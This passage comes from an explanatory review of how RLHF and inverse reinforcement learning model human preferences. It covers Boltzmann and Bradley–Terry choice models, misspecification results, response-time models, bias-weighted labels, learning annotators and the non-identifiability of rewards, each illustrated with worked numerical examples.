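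Later work by Skalse and Abate is more pessimistic. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that none of the three standard human models, including the Boltzmann model, is generally robust to small changes in behaviour, because very different rewards can produce nearly the same behaviour. With β = 1, a person whose reward for A is 0.01 higher than for B picks A 50.25% of the time. If the rewards are swapped, the figure is 49.75%, so a shift of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

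This result and the hopeful theorem measure error differently, which is why they seem to conflict. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters, so confusing +0.01 with −0.01 is a tiny error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this distance can be small between rewards that rank policies in opposite ways and large between rewards that rank them identically. They also object that the theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward, which is usually false, and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds.

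The objection about distance is strongest when β is unknown. If β is 1, someone with a reward gap of 0.01 hardly cares which option wins. But the same choices could come from someone who has a strong preference and chooses very carelessly.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

Some of these results matter less for RLHF. The construction with the thin sliver needs continuous actions, but a comparison has only two outcomes. Many of the biases that Chan and colleagues simulated are planning errors, which matter less when an annotator is comparing two finished answers. The hopeful theorem is also harder to apply, because it requires log-concavity. Bradley–Terry can meet that condition when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but it generally doesn't hold in the parameters of a neural network, which is what a reward model is.

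Skalse and Abate's reassuring result about the best policy can also fail for comparisons. Suppose A is a correct answer that takes effort to check, B is wrong but fluent, and C is obviously bad. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 51 times and C 51 times, while B beats C 99 times. The majority is right about every pair, but when all pairs appear equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total wins (148 for B, 102 for A and 50 for C). The fitted reward therefore puts B, the wrong answer, about 0.7 above A, the correct one.

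Majority preferences can also form a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. If the preferred option wins 73% of the time in each comparison, the model gives all three options the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each option in every pair.

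The same work reports that when annotators want different things, developers can't identify the mix of preferences from comparisons of two answers. They need people to rank at least three.

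## Which better human models have been built, and do they work?

Unlike ranking three or more answers, timing an ordinary comparison takes annotators no extra effort. The times are informative because people tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they hardly care. Several newer human models use response times to learn how strong each person's preferences are, a step towards the personal models that Lindner and El-Assady wanted.

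### Personal models: timing the choice

The drift-diffusion model goes back to work on memory by the psychologist Roger Ratcliff in 1978. It treats a choice between A and B as a running tally of evidence:

1. The tally starts at 0.
2. It drifts at a speed v, which is how much more the person values A than B, while random noise pushes it up and down.
3. If the tally reaches +b, the person chooses A. If it reaches −b, the person chooses B. A cautious person has a high threshold b.
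4. The response time is how long the tally takes to reach either threshold.

Two formulas follow:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

mean time = b · tanh(bv) / v

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is Bradley–Terry with β = 2b, so ignoring response times gives the standard model. The second formula adds the information from response times. For a given v and b, the model predicts that choices of A and choices of B take equally long on average, so response time shows the strength of a preference but not its direction, which has to come from the choice.

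Response times help most when one answer nearly always wins. With b = 0.5, widening the gap v from 3 to 5 raises A's share only from 95% to 99%, but cuts the mean time by a third, from 0.15 to 0.10. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses the fact that v equals b times the mean choice (counting A as +1 and B as −1) divided by the mean time. It proves that for simple linear rewards, the error from learning with choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times greatly slows this growth. But it assumes that everyone shares one reward function.

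Echenique and colleagues drop that assumption. Suppose b = 0.5 and annotators fall into two groups:

| Group | Share of annotators | v | Chance of choosing A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefer B | 75% | −1 | 27% | 0.23 |
| Strongly prefer A | 25% | +4 | 98% | 0.12 |

The average v is +0.25, in favour of A. But A wins only about 45% of the comparisons, so fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of −0.21, in favour of B. Dividing the pooled mean choice by the pooled mean time also favours B, giving −0.26.

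Echenique and colleagues solve this by weighting each answer by its speed. Under the formula they derive, a choice that takes 0.05 counts as 8 votes, one that takes 0.12 as about 2.2, and one that takes 0.23 as about 0.4. They prove that the weighted average is unbiased whatever the mix of preferences, even if each annotator is anonymous and answers only once. The threshold b doesn't have to be known in advance, because they estimate it from the fastest answers.

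Whether −0.21 is the wrong answer depends on the goal. A developer who wants to follow the majority should pick B. Echenique and colleagues want to maximize average utility, which gives more weight to a minority with strong preferences.

Their method also needs everyone to have the same threshold. A cautious annotator with b = 1 and v = 4 takes 0.25 on average, longer than the people who mildly prefer B, and so seems to have a weak preference. Reading time causes a similar problem, because a long answer takes longer to read no matter how much the annotator likes it. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both.

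The method was tested on simulated data and on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one up to a year later. The target was the average of Bradley–Terry fits made separately for each person. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match in direction, the method reached about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 using choices alone. The gain is small, and the choices are much simpler than comparisons of chatbot answers.

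### When response times are unreliable

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparing the speeds of different people by sorting each annotator's comparisons separately, from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to give faster choices wider reward gaps. A dummy entry with a gap of 0 sits at the bottom of each list, which pushes the gap between the chosen and rejected answers above 0. The training loss treats the order as a series of Boltzmann choices, in which the first comparison is picked from the whole list, the second from the rest, and so on. For a list with a single comparison, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

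In synthetic tests, where some simulated annotators were much faster than others, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's performance using 61–83% as much data. The advantage shrank as the simulated response times became noisier.

The team then tried MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. Response times didn't help. The workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, which may have obscured the link between response time and preference strength. Ranking comparisons by how much four annotators agreed worked better. This method scored 3.0 percentage points higher than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and matched Bradley–Terry's score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several labels per pair, and agreement reflects how clear-cut the pair is, so using it doesn't make the model more personal.

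### Personal models: habits

People also differ in their habits. Suppose someone who wants the shortest walk to work takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. The Boltzmann model treats each day's choice as independent, so it still predicts route B on the fifth day.

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead. The probability that a person follows a policy is proportional to exp(β × the policy's expected total reward). After four trips by route A, policies that favour A become much more likely, so the model predicts A.

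The researchers tested the new model on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. It predicted real players far better than the Boltzmann model did, and about as well as a model trained to imitate people on much more data. It adapted to a player in less than three minutes of play. However, the researchers gave it the reward function, so it didn't have to infer one. They hope it will also improve reward inference, which is harder because someone who keeps taking route A may prefer that route for its view.

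### Contextual models: a separate β for each label

Horter and colleagues try to correct for cognitive biases, which depend on the question. In a classic example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

For each label, an AI judge estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a bias. The label then gets its own β:

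β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets where β falls, and k sets how sharply. In the larger test, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a label with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998 and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002.

To see why this can work, take a question with one sound and one biased answer. Three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the sound answer. Let d be the sound answer's reward minus the biased answer's. Training minimises

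loss = −log σ(β₁·d) − 3·log σ(−β₂·d)

where β₁ belongs to the sound label and β₂ to the biased ones. If the two are equal, the loss is lowest at d = −ln(3)/β, which favours the biased answer for any fixed β. If they differ, the slope of the loss at d = 0 is (3β₂ − β₁)/2. Once β₁ is more than three times β₂, the slope is negative and training pushes d above 0. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.2, d settles at about 0.74, in favour of the sound answer.

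The sign can flip only because β depends on which answer the annotator chose. When Horter and colleagues had the judge assess only the question, all four labels got the same β and the benefit disappeared. The chatbot trained this way gave the sound answer 9.4% of the time on BRU, a small set of questions about biases, compared with 9.9% with a fixed β and 54.6% when the judge assessed only the chosen answer. A β that varies only with the context therefore can't correct a bias that most annotators share.

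When β depends on the choice, the formula no longer describes how people choose, and the method becomes a way of weighting evidence. In the example above, the formula gives a 68% chance of choosing the sound answer and a 46% chance of choosing the biased one, which adds up to 114%.

On the larger dataset, CogBias, the chatbot gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time after training with this method, compared with 42.4% before training and less than 2% after training with a fixed β. Horter and colleagues simulated the biased labels, which outnumbered the sound ones three to one, and every question had a known best answer.

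The results also depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the method beat the fixed-β baseline by over 80 percentage points. For the four types where it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most 1 point. The method was compared only with fixed and random values of β, so the results don't show whether including the human labels was better than using the judge alone.

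Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since an AI system overrules what people say they prefer. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that chatbots shouldn't pass these biases on to users, who may accept the answers with little questioning. The reply works for the Linda problem, where logic determines the right answer, but it is weaker for a preference such as liking confident answers, which could be a bias or a taste.

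### Dynamic models: people who learn and tire

Someone new to a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers. An observer who treats the early choices as near-optimal will misjudge the person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from choices alone while the person is still learning. The answer depends on how the person learns.

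In one case, they assume only that the person's average shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero. The observer can then find the best option by assuming it is whatever the person chose last. The observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the person's. But no method can guarantee recovering the rewards of all the options. For example, if someone watches only thrillers, the observer can't tell whether they prefer comedies to documentaries.

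In the other case, the person keeps choosing by the Boltzmann formula, with a known β, while their estimates of the rewards approach the true values. Because the person continues to make mistakes, the observer can infer the rewards from how often they choose each option. If β = 1 and the person watches 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries, the reward for thrillers is about 0.7 higher than for comedies and about 1.8 higher than for documentaries.

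These results are theorems, and some of the cases Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider remain conjectures. The true rewards also stay fixed, so the theory covers learning but not fatigue or changing tastes.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress shifts annotators' labels. Annotators may move between moderating distressing content and ranking chatbot answers, or encounter distressing material while ranking. If stressed annotators tend to prefer answers that offer immediate, intense emotional validation, the reward model will learn to score such answers higher.

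Suppose rested annotators prefer a measured answer by 1 and strained annotators prefer a validating one by 1.5. If 60% of the labels come from strained annotators, the measured answer is chosen only 40% of the time. As with the length bias, collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't help.

This is a hypothesis with five testable predictions and an audit plan, but no data. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and much less comes from preference ranking. Preference datasets rarely record how long an annotator had been working or what they had seen before. The audit would look for the validating style in public models, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't claim it could identify how any particular model was trained.

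### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a limit that applies to all these models. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. An observer sees only the behaviour. If an annotator always picks the longer answer, at least three descriptions fit perfectly:

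- The annotator values length and always chooses well.
- The annotator dislikes length and always chooses badly.
- The annotator has no preference and picks the longer answer out of habit.

More data can't separate them, because all three predict the same choices.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the reward and the planner barely lengthens the program, so a person's true reward and its opposite are about equally simple. They also argue, without a full proof, that a realistic account of someone's biases is more complex than the absurd alternatives.

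An observer therefore has to assume something about what people want or how they err. Response times don't remove this need, since a fast answer may come from a strong preference or a careless annotator, and assuming a shared threshold rules out the second explanation without testing it. Horter and colleagues get their assumptions from the AI judge. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational and so must already share assumptions of this kind.

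In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well human biases can be learned under weak assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks. They then trained a neural network to model the planning of simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness.

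Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain from learning the bias, even when the researchers supplied some of the rewards. A better network might make learning the bias worthwhile, but it would still need the assumptions. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about biases.

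### Training people to fit the model

Developers could train people to fit the model instead of changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried this on multi-step tasks where people compare clips of behaviour.

The standard model for such clips adds up each clip's rewards and applies the Boltzmann formula to the totals. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed using regret instead, which measures how far each move falls short of the best available move. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step and earns 50 at its destination. One clip shows two steps towards the destination and the other two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. But the second van ends up four steps further from the destination than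 the first, so its regret is 4 and the first van's is 0. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar example with the same numbers.

Knox and colleagues found that a model based on regret fitted human preferences better than the standard model based on summed reward, and led to better learned rewards. The regret model keeps the Boltzmann form and only replaces summed reward with regret. The difference rarely matters yet for chatbots, because most RLHF compares single answers, where the two models are largely the same.

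Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the rewards in a delivery game like this one, then tried to get them to choose as one model or the other predicts.

| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Choices closer to the model? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's total or regret | Total reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
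| Teach people the model | Total reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | Total reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Total reward | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The researchers judged the results in the last column from performance curves, without a significance test. Showing people the totals or regrets is only a proof of concept, since real developers don't know the reward. Rewording the question is the easiest option. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", moved choices a little towards total reward.

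Training people to follow the regret model didn't carry over to a new game, perhaps because calculating regret tired them out. They may also have had less room to improve. In the new game, untrained people fitted the regret model better than people trained on total reward fitted the total-reward model. It may be easier to adopt the model people already follow than to train them to follow a different one.

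Training people is one way around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the developers prescribe the planner, the rule people use to choose, instead of guessing it. But they still have to check that people follow it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check because they had taught everyone the rewards, whereas annotators who compare chatbot answers use their own. Even an annotator who has learned the rule perfectly may overrate a long answer.
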